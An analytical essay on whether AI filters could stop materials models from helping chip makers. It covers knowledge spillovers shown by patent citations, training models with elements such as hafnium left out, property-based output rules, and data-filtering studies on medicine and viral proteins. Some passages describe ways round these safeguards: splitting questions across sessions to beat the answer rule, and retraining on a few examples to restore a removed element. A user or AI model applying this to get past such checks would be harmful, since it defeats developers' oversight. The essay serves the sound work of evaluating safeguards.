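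Engineers often dope silicon by heating it in a gas that contains the dopant, whose atoms then diffuse into the surface. Calvin Fuller developed this technique at Bell Labs in the early 1950s. In 1954 he, Daryl Chapin and Gerald Pearson used it to make the first practical silicon solar cell, and within about a year their colleagues had applied it to transistors. Diffusion then became a standard step in making chips. Kavlak and colleagues found that the solar industry later took its production furnaces from chip makers.

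Electrochemical memory is a newer example of knowledge passing between batteries and chips. Each cell resembles a tiny battery, with a solid electrolyte between two layers that can store ions. One layer also carries a current along its length. A voltage pulse moves ions into or out of that layer, which changes how well it conducts, and the ions stay in place after the pulse ends. Engineers can set the conductance to many levels, so one cell can store more values than the 0 or 1 of an ordinary memory cell.

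Such cells could do arithmetic as well as store numbers. Each one passes a current equal to its conductance G times the voltage V across it, and currents that meet on a shared wire add up:

I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + … + GₙVₙ

Most of the computation in AI models consists of sums of this kind. A digital chip must fetch the stored numbers before multiplying them, which takes time and energy. A grid of memory cells would multiply the numbers where they are stored. Engineers call this analogue computing because the answer is a current that can take any value within a range.

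In 2017 a team led by Sandia National Laboratories built a cell of this kind from lithium cobalt oxide, a common battery cathode material. Its electrolyte was a glassy lithium compound that Oak Ridge National Laboratory had developed for thin-film batteries in the early 1990s. Chip factories avoid lithium because its ions drift through silicon dioxide and disturb transistors. Other groups have therefore built versions that move hydrogen or oxygen ions.

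The solid battery electrolyte, one of the four test results, is therefore not as harmless as it first appeared. Batteries and electrochemical memory cells both need a solid electrolyte, but a battery needs it to carry many ions for hours, while a memory cell needs a few ions to move in far less than a millisecond and then stay in place. The processors that train today's large AI models do not use electrochemical memory, so for now a filter that blocked battery electrolytes would mostly produce false alarms. That could change if electrochemical memory succeeds.

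### Counting patent citations

Examples can show that knowledge moved in a given direction, but not how often. Economists measure how much moved by counting patent citations. A patent lists earlier patents relevant to its claims, so when a chip patent cites a solar patent, some knowledge may have passed from solar cells to chips.

Noailly and Shestalova (2013), in *Knowledge spillovers from renewable energy technologies*, used 156,312 energy patent applications filed in 17 European countries from 1978 to 2006, about a quarter of them on renewable energy or batteries. They collected the later patents that cited these applications, including American and Japanese ones, and left out companies' citations of their own patents. In *On which technologies do renewable energy innovations build on?* (2013), they instead examined what the energy patents had cited.

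| Measure | Solar | Batteries |
|---|---|---|
| Share of citations received that came from the same technology | 62% | 59% |
| Share of citations from outside power generation that came from semiconductors | 13% | 2% |
| Share of citing patents that drew on at least one patent from outside power generation | 55% | 71% |

Semiconductors were the largest outside user of solar patents, just ahead of civil engineering at 12%. But citations from outside power generation made up only a little over a third of the total, so semiconductors accounted for roughly

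0.13 × 0.36 ≈ 0.05

or 5% of all citations to solar patents. The same calculation for batteries gives less than 1%.

Much of that 5% probably never reached a processor, because the semiconductor field also covers light detectors, LEDs and display electronics. It may include some solar research too, since the patent codes that Noailly and Shestalova chose for solar cells leave out the code for manufacturing light-sensitive devices. Their solar class also includes solar heating, which causes an error in the opposite direction and probably explains most of the citations from civil engineering and from heating equipment (11%). Without those two fields, the semiconductor share of outside citations would be about 17% instead of 13%.

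These are shares of the knowledge that came out of solar research. For concerns about chips, the relevant figure is the share of the chip industry's knowledge that came from solar cells, which must be tiny. All the renewable and battery patents together received about 47,000 citations. Even if every one had gone to a solar patent, fewer than 2,500 would have come from semiconductor patents, in a period when inventors filed hundreds of thousands of semiconductor patents.

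The flow of knowledge towards energy is harder to compare with this figure. Noailly and Shestalova do not say how many of the outside patents that solar inventors cited were about semiconductors, and the last row of the table counts patents, while the other two rows count citations. Nemet (2012), in *Inter-technology knowledge spillovers for energy technologies*, gives a partial answer from US patents granted between 1976 and 2006. Energy patents that cited work from outside their field later received more citations themselves, a common sign of importance. The important ones drew heavily on chemical, electronic and electrical patents and very little on computing. Patent classifications usually put semiconductor devices under electronics, so chips may well be among the sources.

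Nemet and Johnson also tested other fields and, according to Noailly and Shestalova, found no such benefit from outside knowledge for important computer patents. This fits the view that more knowledge flows out of computing than into it, but only loosely, because a computer patent need not involve any new material.

Battery technology seems to draw mainly on other battery technology. André Hemmelder and colleagues used AI to sort battery patents by chemistry, then traced how the patents built on one another. They found that a great deal of knowledge passes from lithium-ion to sodium-ion batteries, according to *Study shows* (2026), a notice from the German science news service idw. Between some types of lithium-ion battery, idw adds, the exchange is even stronger than development within a single type. The study covers only batteries, so it doesn't show what chip makers might have learned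 from them.

### What citations miss

A citation shows that a later patent touches on an earlier one, but not that the inventor had read the earlier patent, and still less that the invention would have failed or come later without it. Patent examiners add many of the citations. Noailly and Shestalova mention an estimate that puts the share at 63% for US patents granted from 2001 to 2003. They also quote the conclusion of a survey of research managers that citations are a "noisy signal" of who learned from whom. The noise matters less when economists compare citation shares across thousands of patents, as long as examiners don't favour one field over another.

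Missing citations are a more serious problem. Companies often keep process know-how secret instead of patenting it. Berkeley Lab's *Knowledge as a Resource* points out that outside knowledge often reaches energy companies inside specialised equipment, and a company that buys a furnace doesn't cite the knowledge behind it. Some ideas can't be patented at all. Paul Maycock, a US official, had worked in the semiconductor industry and seen chips become cheaper as factories made more of them. In 1975 he plotted the same pattern for solar panels, as *How cheap solar power could have arrived decades ago* recounts. His idea was valuable for solar policy but would not appear in any count of patents.

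Leaving out a company's citations of its own work makes sense for finding benefits that the company can't keep for itself, but it also hides knowledge that passes between its solar and chip divisions. For example, Fuller's diffusion method went from Bell Labs' solar cell to Bell Labs' transistors.

The data also end in 2006, before either hafnium insulators in processors or alumina on solar cells reached mass production. They therefore do not cover any borrowing by the makers of modern AI chips.

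Detailed histories get closer to causes. Kolesnikov, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework and Methodology for Analyzing Technology Spillover Processes*, reconstructed the development of three silicon solar innovations and traced the individual transfers of knowledge behind them. They concluded that knowledge from other fields had played a critical role in all three. But like Nemet, and like Kavlak and colleagues, they studied what energy technology had received. *How has external knowledge contributed to lithium-ion batteries for the energy transition?* uses interviews to study the same question for batteries. This focus is natural for people who want cheaper clean energy, but research that looks only for knowledge entering energy technology will find few transfers in the other direction. Kavlak and colleagues say that solar innovations may have helped other industries in turn,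 but do not examine this further.

### Whether AI could change the direction

Despite these gaps, the evidence suggests that more knowledge has passed from electronics to silicon solar cells than the other way. The histories and the citation counts both support this, and they have different weaknesses. There is less evidence on batteries. Very little knowledge passed from battery patents to semiconductors before 2006, but nobody has shown that much passed from chips to batteries either.

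This pattern reflects who had money and shouldn't be treated as a law. Chip makers could afford very pure silicon and expensive furnaces decades before solar companies could, so they solved many of the shared problems first. If the money had gone to solar cells instead, some of the same discoveries would probably have passed from solar cells to chips. Solar companies are now much bigger and have their own reasons to pay for research on silicon surfaces.

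A materials AI might also find uses that specialists miss. A solar researcher who develops a coating has little reason to work out what it would do in a transistor. A system that has already calculated the film's dielectric constant, band gap and defects could compare them with the needs of every industry with almost no extra computation. If knowledge has stayed in its own field mainly because nobody looked for uses elsewhere, such a system could help much more of it pass between fields.

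The historical cases give mixed support to that idea. Solar researchers were already trying contacts like those in TOPCon cells in the 1980s, so they had noticed the transistor work. They lacked a way to make such contacts cheaply on large cells, and a system that only spots connections would not have supplied one. The lithium electrolyte is a better example of a missed use, since about 25 years passed between the thin-film battery and the Sandia memory cell. But demand for AI hardware was much weaker in the 1990s, so the delay need not mean that anyone overlooked the electrolyte.

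The claim that AI will reverse the flow is therefore plausible but has almost no direct evidence. If a solar or battery company runs a materials AI for its own work and keeps the results private, the history is a fairly good reason to think a chip filter would achieve little. The history is a much weaker reason if the company publishes everything, because chip makers can then search the results with their own AI.

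We can't use this history to predict what happens when a chip maker uses the system directly. Patent citations record what chip engineers learned from research that other people did for other purposes. An engineer with access to a general materials AI can ask for an insulator with a high dielectric constant and few defects on silicon, instead of waiting for a solar researcher to find a useful film by chance.

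## Materials models trained with whole elements left out

A developer might remove the elements used in chips from a materials AI's training data to keep it from answering a chip engineer's request for a gate insulator. Obvious choices are silicon; hafnium, which modern gate insulators contain; and germanium, which chip makers mix into silicon to make some transistors faster. A model trained without any hafnium compounds might be unable to recommend one.

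Materials scientists have already run experiments like this because they want models that can find new materials. They test whether a model can predict the behaviour of elements missing from its training data. A developer who leaves out elements to limit what a model can predict would want it to score badly on these tests.

### From atoms to a list of candidates

A typical materials model takes a crystal structure as input, meaning a list of atoms and their positions. Many models treat the crystal as a graph, with a point for each atom and a line between neighbours. Each atom starts with a set of numbers that describes its element. The model repeatedly updates these numbers using those of the neighbouring atoms and the distances to them, then combines the results into one estimate, such as the crystal's energy or band gap.

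Most of the training examples come from density functional theory (DFT), an approximate method for solving the quantum mechanical equations for a material's electrons. One DFT calculation can take hours, while a trained model gives an estimate in well under a second.

Some models, known as interatomic potentials, predict the energy E of any arrangement of atoms, including ones that are moving or out of place. The force on an atom then follows from how the energy changes with the atom's position x:

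F = −dE/dx

A computer can use the forces between atoms to simulate a crystal melting or an ion drifting through a battery electrolyte. A universal potential is a single model that covers most of the periodic table. *Expanding Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials to 97 Elements Towards Nuclear Applications* (2026) describes extending one such model to heavy radioactive elements.

Researchers can search for new materials by running a fast model over a long list of candidates and keeping the best. Google DeepMind did this in 2023 with GNoME. According to Axios' *An AI boost for developing new materials*, GNoME swapped elements in known crystals to create candidates, and a second model screened candidates using only their chemical formulas. Quantum simulations then checked the most promising ones, and the results became training data. GNoME proposed 2.2 million structures, of which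 381,000 were stable enough to be worth trying to make.

Other models generate crystals with requested properties. *MatterGen* (2023) describes one that works on elements across the periodic table. The model starts from a random arrangement of atoms and removes the randomness in steps until a plausible crystal remains. *Generative Models for Crystalline Materials* (2025) explains that small add-on networks steer this process towards a chosen property, so developers don't have to retrain the whole model for each new target.

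A general model of this kind needs little adjustment to work on chip materials. *AI-driven Inverse Design of Complex Oxide Thin Films for Semiconductor Devices* (2026) restricted MatterGen to hafnium, zirconium and oxygen. The researchers were interested in the ferroelectric form of hafnium oxide, whose energy is about 0.05 electronvolts (eV) per atom above that of the most stable form, so they requested crystals about 0.1 eV per atom above the most stable combination of the same elements to leave some room for error.

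### Taking away one element at a time

Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, ran over 700 tests in which they trained a model without one group of materials and tested it on that group. The group might be every compound containing a certain element, every compound containing any element from a certain row or column of the periodic table, or every crystal with a certain symmetry. Li and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in *Communications Materials* in 2025.

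The researchers used three databases of DFT results: JARVIS (76,000 entries), the Materials Project (146,000) and the Open Quantum Materials Database (about a million). They compared five kinds of model. Two combined many simple decision trees. The other three were neural networks: one that took electron densities as input, a graph network called ALIGNN, and a language model called LLM-Prop that took a written description of each crystal.

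The main results concern formation energy, which is the energy that atoms gain or lose when pure elements combine into a compound. It helps to show whether the compound is stable. Li and colleagues scored the predictions with R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts the average scores 0. A score of 0.95 means the typical error is about 22% of the typical spread in the data, since √0.05 ≈ 0.22.

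When the training data included no materials containing a given element, ALIGNN scored above 0.95 in 85% of the Materials Project tests, and XGBoost, one of the simple tree models, did so in 68%. ALIGNN still scored between 0.95 and 0.97 when Li and colleagues removed the whole fourth, fifth or sixth row of the periodic table. The fourth row includes germanium, titanium, iron, copper and gallium, and the sixth includes hafnium.

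Hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen were the main exceptions. For hydrogen and fluorine, the scores fell below zero, which means the models did worse than guessing the average would have. However, the errors were mostly in the same direction. ALIGNN overestimated the energies of nearly all the hydrogen and oxygen compounds, but its predictions still correlated with the true values, at 0.7 for hydrogen and 0.9 for oxygen (1 would be a perfect straight line). A model trained without oxides can therefore still rank them in roughly the right order. Li and colleagues note that a simple linear correction can fix errors of this kind, so a user who knew the true energies of a few oxides could remove much of the error.

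### Why a model can guess hafnium but not oxygen

ALIGNN describes an element by basic facts, such as its row and column in the periodic table and how strongly it attracts electrons. Hafnium sits directly below zirconium and behaves very much like it, so when ALIGNN is trained without hafnium and then tested on hafnium oxide, the input differs only slightly from zirconium oxide. No element resembles oxygen as closely as zirconium resembles hafnium.

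Li and colleagues checked this explanation by looking at how ALIGNN represented each crystal internally. When they left out magnesium, 76% of the magnesium compounds fell in regions that the training examples covered well, compared with 13% of the oxygen compounds when they left out oxygen. They traced the failures for hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen mainly to unfamiliar chemistry rather than unfamiliar arrangements of atoms.

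More training data didn't help in the hard cases. When Li and colleagues increased the training set from 10,000 crystals to a million, all without hydrogen, the error on hydrogen compounds grew about fivefold. Easier cases needed little data. In a dataset of about 1,200 structures made from the six metals from chromium through copper, XGBoost scored 0.87 to 0.93 on whichever metal was left out of training.

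For a stronger filter, a developer could also withhold the basic facts and give every element an arbitrary label. The model would then have no information showing that hafnium resembles zirconium. LLM-Prop comes close to this because it processes element names as ordinary text. It was the worst model in most of the one-element tests, although it did well when the training data included every element. But the periodic table is in chemistry textbooks, so a user could restore the missing facts and retrain the model. Arbitrary labels would also make the model worse at rare elements that matter to battery and catalyst researchers.

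Li and colleagues do not list silicon, germanium or hafnium among their failures. Leaving hafnium out of the training data would therefore probably do little to stop a model like ALIGNN from recognising a stable hafnium compound. Leaving out hafnium's whole column of the periodic table, which includes titanium and zirconium, might do more. ALIGNN did worse than the tree models when columns in that part of the table were missing, but the network that used electron densities did well there.

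Removing oxygen would do the most harm to the model's knowledge of chip insulators, but nearly every other user needs oxygen included. The alumina on solar cells, lithium cobalt oxide cathodes and the sensing layers in ion-sensitive transistors are all oxides.

### Properties closer to a working chip

A chip maker needs to know much more than whether a compound is stable, including how fast electrons move through it and how many defects form where it meets silicon. Formation energy doesn't directly measure either property, so a model could predict the formation energies of hafnium compounds perfectly and still predict these properties poorly.

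*MatFold* (Witman and Schindler, 2024) tested some properties closer to these needs, including the work function, the energy needed to pull an electron out of a surface. The work function helps determine which metal suits a transistor gate, the choice that Intel kept secret. The model's average error was 0.094 eV with random surfaces held back and 0.149 eV with a whole element held back. An error of 0.149 eV would shift a transistor's turn-on voltage by about 0.15 volts, nearly half the usual value in a 1-volt chip. The filtered model could still help narrow the search for a gate metal, but neither it nor the unfiltered model is precise enough to use for the final choice.

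They also tested models on the energy needed to remove one atom from a crystal, which helps predict how many such defects will form. Leaving an element out of the training data raised the average error to about 2.5 times its level in random tests, and adding more data on other elements did not reduce it. This is better evidence for a training-data filter, although the dataset covered only 18 elements and about 250 crystals. It also dealt with atoms missing inside a crystal, while the defects that cause problems in transistors and solar cells are at an interface.

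*Benchmarking bandgap prediction in semiconductors under experimental and realistic evaluation settings* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used laboratory measurements of 1,705 materials and left out whole chemical families. Silicides (compounds of silicon with a metal) and antimonides were generally the hardest to predict, but the dataset contained few examples of either, so this is weak evidence that a developer could hide silicon chemistry from a model by leaving it out. Even when no family was deliberately left out, the models' average errors were 24 to 30% of the true gap, or about 0.3 eV for a gap the size of silicon's.

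Predictions about surfaces show the same pattern as those about oxygen. *Surface Stability Modeling with Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025) reports tests of how well potentials predict the energy needed to split a crystal in two. Splitting a crystal leaves broken bonds like the ones that trap charge on silicon. Models trained on the broad OMat24 dataset scored above 0.88. One trained only on catalyst surfaces scored −2.56, probably because its data contained no complete crystals. A developer could therefore disable a model's predictions about surfaces by removing ordinary crystals from its training data, but hardly anyone could use the resulting model.

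The results for potentials depend heavily on the chemistry. *Benchmarking Compositional Generalisation for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Nourollah, Leoni and Khalid, 2026) tested models on new molecules built on principles that the models could have learned from their training data. Errors were often ten times higher than on familiar molecules, even for models trained on millions of molecules. By contrast, *Advancing Universal Deep Learning for Electronic-Structure Hamiltonian Prediction of Materials* (2025) reports a very small error on a structure containing neon, which was absent from training. The model's input included a rough physical calculation of the electrons, so it did not depend on having seen the element. However, this result covers only one structure, and neon hardly bonds with anything.

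### Putting a missing element back

A filter that works at release may not work for long, because a user can train the model further. In *Enhancing Machine Learning Potentials through Transfer Learning across Chemical Elements*, Röcken and Zavadlav (2025) measured how much data this takes by training a potential on silicon alone, then continuing its training on germanium. Both elements are among the most important to chips.

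With ten germanium examples, the average energy error fell below 0.043 eV per atom, a common standard of accuracy in chemistry. A model trained from scratch needed all 195 examples to reach that accuracy. Röcken and Zavadlav used another 22 germanium examples to tune the training, so the method required 32 DFT calculations in total, which a small research group could easily run. The silicon training did not improve predictions of how atoms arrange themselves in liquid germanium.

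In *Learning Between the Lines*, Soyemi, Barros and colleagues (2026) did something similar with metals. They had built a potential for alloys of 12 metals, including hafnium, and added gold by training it on 1,170 structures of pure gold. They then tested it on 1,992 mixtures of gold with the other metals. None of these mixtures were in its training data. It reached an R² of 0.99, so it ranked the mixtures by energy almost correctly.

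That score is less impressive than it looks because Soyemi and colleagues squeezed and stretched the alloys over a wide range of volumes, which spreads out the energies and makes a high R² easier to reach. The average error was 0.21 eV per atom, about four times the energy difference between the ordinary and ferroelectric forms of hafnium oxide. A chip maker could not use a model this inaccurate to predict which form would appear. Soyemi and colleagues expect a little data on a specific alloy to fix the remaining error, but they haven't yet tested materials with more directional bonds, such as silicon and its oxides.

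### Clues in the text of old papers

Models can learn about materials from text as well as from data on atoms. In 2019 Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues at Berkeley Lab trained a simple language model, Word2vec, on about 3.3 million abstracts, mostly from materials science, with no chemical knowledge built in. Word2vec gives every word a list of numbers and adjusts them so that words in similar contexts have similar numbers.

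Tshitoyan and colleagues then ranked materials by how close their numbers were to those of the word "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity. Some of the closest materials had never appeared in an abstract as thermoelectrics. To test the ranking, they trained the model only on abstracts published before a given year and compared its top choices with later papers. Researchers later studied those choices as thermoelectrics far more often than materials picked at random. The abstracts therefore held clues to later research, though a material that many people study doesn't necessarily work well.

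The obvious training-data filter for chips would drop every abstract about transistors. The remaining abstracts would still describe hafnium oxide as a heat-resistant insulator with a high dielectric constant and low current leakage, because people who make capacitors and sensors also care about these properties. The 2019 experiment held back papers by date rather than subject, so it doesn't show how much a filter by subject would remove. It does suggest that a material's suitability for a use can be implicit in papers that never mention that use.

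Language models have since taken on a much larger role. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from models trained for one task to systems that read papers, plan experiments, and use simulation software and robotic laboratories. MatterChat, from Berkeley Lab, joins a language model to an interatomic potential. The potential can supply knowledge of atoms that the language model lacks, which could weaken a filter based on arbitrary labels. The developers chose training data rich in properties "fundamental to microelectronics design". Berkeley Lab's examples are formation energy and band gap, which solar researchers also need.

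### Blocking the best insulators

The developer could instead train the model on everything and filter its answers. A simple rule would block any stable compound with a dielectric constant κ of at least 15 and a band gap of at least 3 eV. The 3 eV limit is based on silicon, which has a band gap of 1.1 eV. To keep leakage low, the insulator should have a barrier of about 1 eV for electrons and another of about 1 eV for holes, the positive charges that also carry current. Adding both barriers to silicon's band gap gives about 3.1 eV.

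Hafnium oxide easily meets both conditions, with a κ of 20 or more and a gap of about 5.7 eV, according to *Physics-Based Factorized Machine Learning for Predicting Ionic Dielectric Tensors* (2025). Few other materials do, because a high κ tends to come with a narrow gap, and this makes the rule look precise.

Riebesell, Surta and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Pareto front of band gap and permittivity*, searched for exceptions with one machine-learning model for each property. They made one candidate, Bi₂Zr₂O₇, and measured a κ of 20.5 and a gap of 2.27 eV, which met all their targets. The rule would correctly let this compound through, since its gap is too narrow for a gate on silicon. But a rule has to use predicted gaps. If a model predicts a gap 25% too low, an insulator with a true gap of 3.5 eV appears to have one of 2.6 eV and gets through. The developer could catch it by lowering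 the limit to 2 eV, but the rule would then also block Bi₂Zr₂O₇.

The limit on κ has a similar problem. Alumina was among Intel's early candidates for the gate, but its κ is only about 9. A limit low enough to include alumina would also block the coating on most new solar panels.

Even a perfectly accurate rule would block materials for storing energy. In *High Dielectric Ternary Oxides from Crystal Structure Prediction and High-throughput Screening* (2019), researchers looked for capacitor materials by the same two properties. The energy that a capacitor's insulator can hold per unit of volume is

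U = ½ κε₀E²

where E is the electric field across it and ε₀ is the same constant of nature as in the formula for a transistor gate. At a field of 100 volts per micrometre, a material with a κ of 20 holds about 0.89 joules per cubic centimetre, and silicon dioxide about 0.17. A wide gap helps because it lets the material withstand a stronger field before it breaks down. The designer of a capacitor for an electric car therefore wants much the same numbers as the designer of a transistor gate. *Scalable Dielectric Tensor Predictions for Inorganic Materials using Equivariant Graph Neural Networks* (2026) likewise screens for a high κ and a wide gap, and mentions uses in communications and energy.

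Some of the blocked capacitor materials would be false alarms, because they react with silicon or don't form good thin films. A more detailed rule could let these through, but it would still block the materials that would work in both devices.

A strict definition of "stable" would exclude the ferroelectric form of hafnium oxide, which could be useful in logic and memory but is not the most stable form. A definition that allowed an extra 0.1 eV per atom would include it, along with many crystals that nobody can make.

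Users could also get around the rule fairly easily by asking for κ in one session and the band gap in another, then combining the two lists. For known materials, they may not need the AI at all. By 2019, according to *High Dielectric Ternary Oxides*, researchers had already calculated both properties for more than 1,800 oxide structures. The rule is more useful for new compounds, where no public table exists, if the developer controls every copy of the model.

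### The four test results

| Test result | Hafnium, silicon and germanium left out of training | Property rule on answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insulator with a high dielectric constant | Probably still found | Blocked, along with capacitor materials |
| Treatment for a silicon surface | Less accurate, for solar cells too | Allowed |
| Solid battery electrolyte | Mostly unaffected | Blocked if κ is high enough |
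| Tuned gate recipe | Unaffected | Allowed |

The entry for the insulator is an inference from formation energies. None of these studies trained a model without hafnium and then used it to predict the κ of hafnium oxide, and the larger errors for defects are some reason to doubt the inference.

Removing hydrogen would block the surface treatment more effectively than removing silicon. Hydrogen repairs the broken bonds in Hsu and colleagues' solar recipe, and it is one of the few elements whose behaviour the models could not infer. But solar engineers would lose the treatment too, and the models would be less useful to everyone who works on fuel cells or hydrogen storage. The property rule doesn't detect the treatment, because a sequence of gases and temperatures has no dielectric constant.

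Most solid electrolytes contain none of the three missing elements, though one of the best known is a compound of lithium, germanium, phosphorus and sulphur. An electrolyte must be a stable insulator and usually has a wide band gap, so it can easily meet two of the rule's three conditions. Whether the rule blocks it then depends on κ, which battery researchers have no particular reason to keep low.

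Both filters fail on the gate recipe, which should have been the easiest case. A model that predicts energies from atomic positions can't write a recipe, so leaving out hafnium makes no difference. A language model that has read papers on chip manufacturing might be able to write one. For instance, it could suggest scavenging oxygen from beneath the gate insulator, and the property rule would allow that answer because the insulator itself isn't new.

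## Models trained without medicine or without viral proteins

A language model can write a gate recipe from memory only if it has learned something about how chip makers build transistors. A developer might therefore delete text on that subject before training and keep everything on solar cells, batteries and catalysts.

The closest experiments removed medicine from language models and kept biology, or removed viral proteins from protein models and kept the proteins of other organisms. In both cases, what was removed and what was kept share much of their underlying science, as chips and solar cells do. None of these experiments involved semiconductors, so any conclusion about chips is an inference.

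### Deleting pages or deleting words

A language model learns to predict text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Researchers measure its errors as loss:

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

Here n is the number of tokens in a text, and each p is the model's probability for the token that came next. A model with a lower loss on medical text usually has more medical knowledge.

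Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on educational web pages. Models this small have no dangerous abilities worth measuring, but one trained on unfiltered data can answer some medical exam questions, so the study used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous abilities.

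Rathi and Radford first had to separate medicine from the rest of biology, and they mostly followed the topics in the exams they planned to use as tests. They put symptoms, drugs, human physiology and virology in the forget domain, and kept non-medical biochemistry and genetics in the retain domain.

They then compared two kinds of training-data filter. In document filtering, a classifier (a small model that labels text) scores each web page, and the developers drop every page above a chosen score. In token filtering, the classifier scores each token instead. With loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. Alternatively, the developers replace each medical token with a marker that means "hidden", so the model never sees it.

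Token filtering suits pages that mix subjects, as most do. The token classifier found medical tokens on about 77% of the web pages. Dropping the 18% of pages that the document classifier flagged removed as much non-medical text as medical text, and the remaining pages still contained scattered medical passages.

Solar research mixes subjects in the same way. A paper on alumina coatings might mention in its introduction that transistors use similar films. A document filter must keep or drop the whole paper, while a token filter could hide only that sentence. But the token filter would then keep the measurements of fixed charge and interface defects, which are more useful to a chip designer than the hidden sentence.

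Labelling would also be harder for chips. Nobody had marked the medical tokens in this collection by hand, so Rathi and Radford used 600 internal signals from an existing language model that respond to medical text. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly triggered at least two of these signals, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that triggered any of them. A small classifier trained on these labels still disagreed with about 11% of them. Deliberately adding even slightly more errors made the filter much less effective. A classifier can use context to tell a transistor gate from a garden gate, but context helps much less with a sentence about broken bonds on silicon, which could come from either industry.

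### How much medicine the models lost

Rathi and Radford expressed the damage as a compute slowdown:

slowdown = F / U

The slowdown is F/U, where F is the computation used to train the filtered model and U is the computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 for document filtering and over 7,000 for token filtering with the hidden marker.

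Larger models in the series also had proportionally more training text, so computation rose roughly with the square of the number of parameters. At medical text, the largest token-filtered model was therefore about as good as an unfiltered model with

1.8 billion / √7,000 ≈ 22 million parameters

That is smaller than the smallest model in the series, so the exact slowdown probably depends on extrapolating from a trend line. The same calculation for document filtering gives about 330 million parameters. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

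The filtered models also scored close to chance on two sets of multiple-choice medical exam questions, one from India and one from the United States. On common health questions, the token-filtered models gave correct answers at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. One of them listed bullying and social media among the causes of botulism, a form of food poisoning. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the models trained with loss masking and with hidden markers both discussed low temperatures, because they had learned the everyday meaning of "cold" from the retained text but not the medical one.

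### What happened to biology

Rathi and Radford found that token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions, much less than it lowered scores on medical questions. It had no effect on scores in other sciences or the humanities.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, ran both kinds of filter again on models of up to about a billion parameters. Instead of counting correct answers, they measured the model's loss on the text of the correct answer, which reveals smaller changes. For their largest models, with about a fifth of the training text removed, loss rose by these amounts compared with an unfiltered model:

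| Exam questions | Document filtering | Token filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 1.27 | 3.04 |
| Biology | 0.44 | 1.01 |
| Other subjects | 0.03 | 0.12 |

Token filtering removed more medicine than document filtering, but both methods damaged biology about a third as much as medicine and hardly affected other subjects. The result was worse on research papers, where document filtering raised the loss on biology papers 1.29 times as much as the loss on medical papers in a model with 113 million parameters.

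A filter's effect on general knowledge is a poor guide to its effect on the science closest to the filtered topic. A model trained without chip text might look undamaged when tested on history, chemistry and arithmetic. To find any damage, a developer would need to test it on solar-cell surfaces, capacitors and light detectors.

Developers can make a filter stricter by lowering the score at which it removes text. Rathi and Radford tested filters that removed between 3% and 50% of tokens, using models with 521 million parameters. Removing more tokens raised the loss on both medicine and biology. For the same increase in loss on medicine, token filtering raised the loss on biology less than document filtering did.

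They also found that a strict filter can make up for a poor classifier if the model is large enough. The filter removes nearly all the medical text and much of the rest, but a large model can still learn the non-medical subjects from what is left. This works for biology because the web has plenty of text about it. Research on thin oxide films on silicon is a much smaller field, and a strict chip filter might leave too little text for a model of any size to learn it.

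### Removing viral proteins

A protein is a chain built from 20 common kinds of amino acid, and a protein language model treats that chain as text. Developers hide some of the amino acids and train the model to fill them in. The training data contain no written facts about biology, so these models are more like the property predictors used in materials science than chatbots are.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained protein language models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on filtered data. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. Their main filter removed about 435,000 viral proteins, or 0.9% of the data. A wider filter also removed 1.9 million non-viral proteins that resemble viral ones.

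One of their tests was to predict the effects of mutations. To score a mutation, they hid the amino acid at that position and compared two probabilities:

score = log p(new amino acid) − log p(original amino acid)

A low score means the mutation is unlikely under the model and probably harmful. The researchers ranked each protein's mutations by score and compared that ranking with the one from laboratory measurements. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings match exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

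In the largest model, the main filter lowered the average rank correlation by 0.124 across 31 sets of measurements on viral proteins. Across 186 sets on non-viral proteins, the average changed by less than 0.009. Models with 150 million parameters or fewer showed no clear effect, partly because small models predict viral mutations poorly with or without a filter. From the smallest model to the largest, the average for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without the filter and by 0.071 with it.

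The fall also varied widely between virus families. For retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, the average correlation fell by 0.342 over six sets of measurements, but for the influenza family it fell by only 0.018 over nine sets. Maiwald and colleagues found that the unfiltered models were best at predicting the sequences of retroviruses, so filtering had more ability to remove. Similarly, a chip filter can remove process know-how only if the unfiltered training data contain it. Companies keep much of this know-how secret, so a filtered model might do no worse than an unfiltered one on many recipes.

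The result for non-viral proteins could hide heavy damage to performance on the few that have close viral relatives. It is an average over proteins from many kinds of organism, and most of those proteins probably have no such relative. In the medical experiments, by contrast, the researchers tested the science closest to medicine separately and found damage.

In the largest model, removing the lookalikes as well as the viral proteins increased the damage to viral sequence prediction by about half, while average performance on non-viral sequences hardly changed. This wider filter removed 1.9 million lookalike proteins but left about 47 million others. For a chip filter, the lookalikes would be papers by solar, sensor and capacitor researchers on the same oxide films. Removing them would deprive solar engineers of research that the filter was supposed to keep.

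### Removing facts and removing physics

Some of the laboratory measurements were of stability, meaning whether a mutated protein keeps its folded shape. Others were of fitness, such as how well a virus with the mutation multiplies. Filtering worsened the two largest models' predictions of viral fitness more than their predictions of viral protein stability.

Maiwald and colleagues conclude only that some kinds of prediction may transfer better than others from non-viral proteins to viral ones. Predictions of stability may transfer better, probably because stability depends on general physics. Viral and human proteins fold under the same forces, and in both, oily amino acids tend to pack into the interior, away from water. A model can learn these patterns from human or bacterial proteins and apply them to a virus. It can learn much less from human proteins about whether a mutation helps a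 virus multiply, because that depends on the particular virus and the cells it infects.

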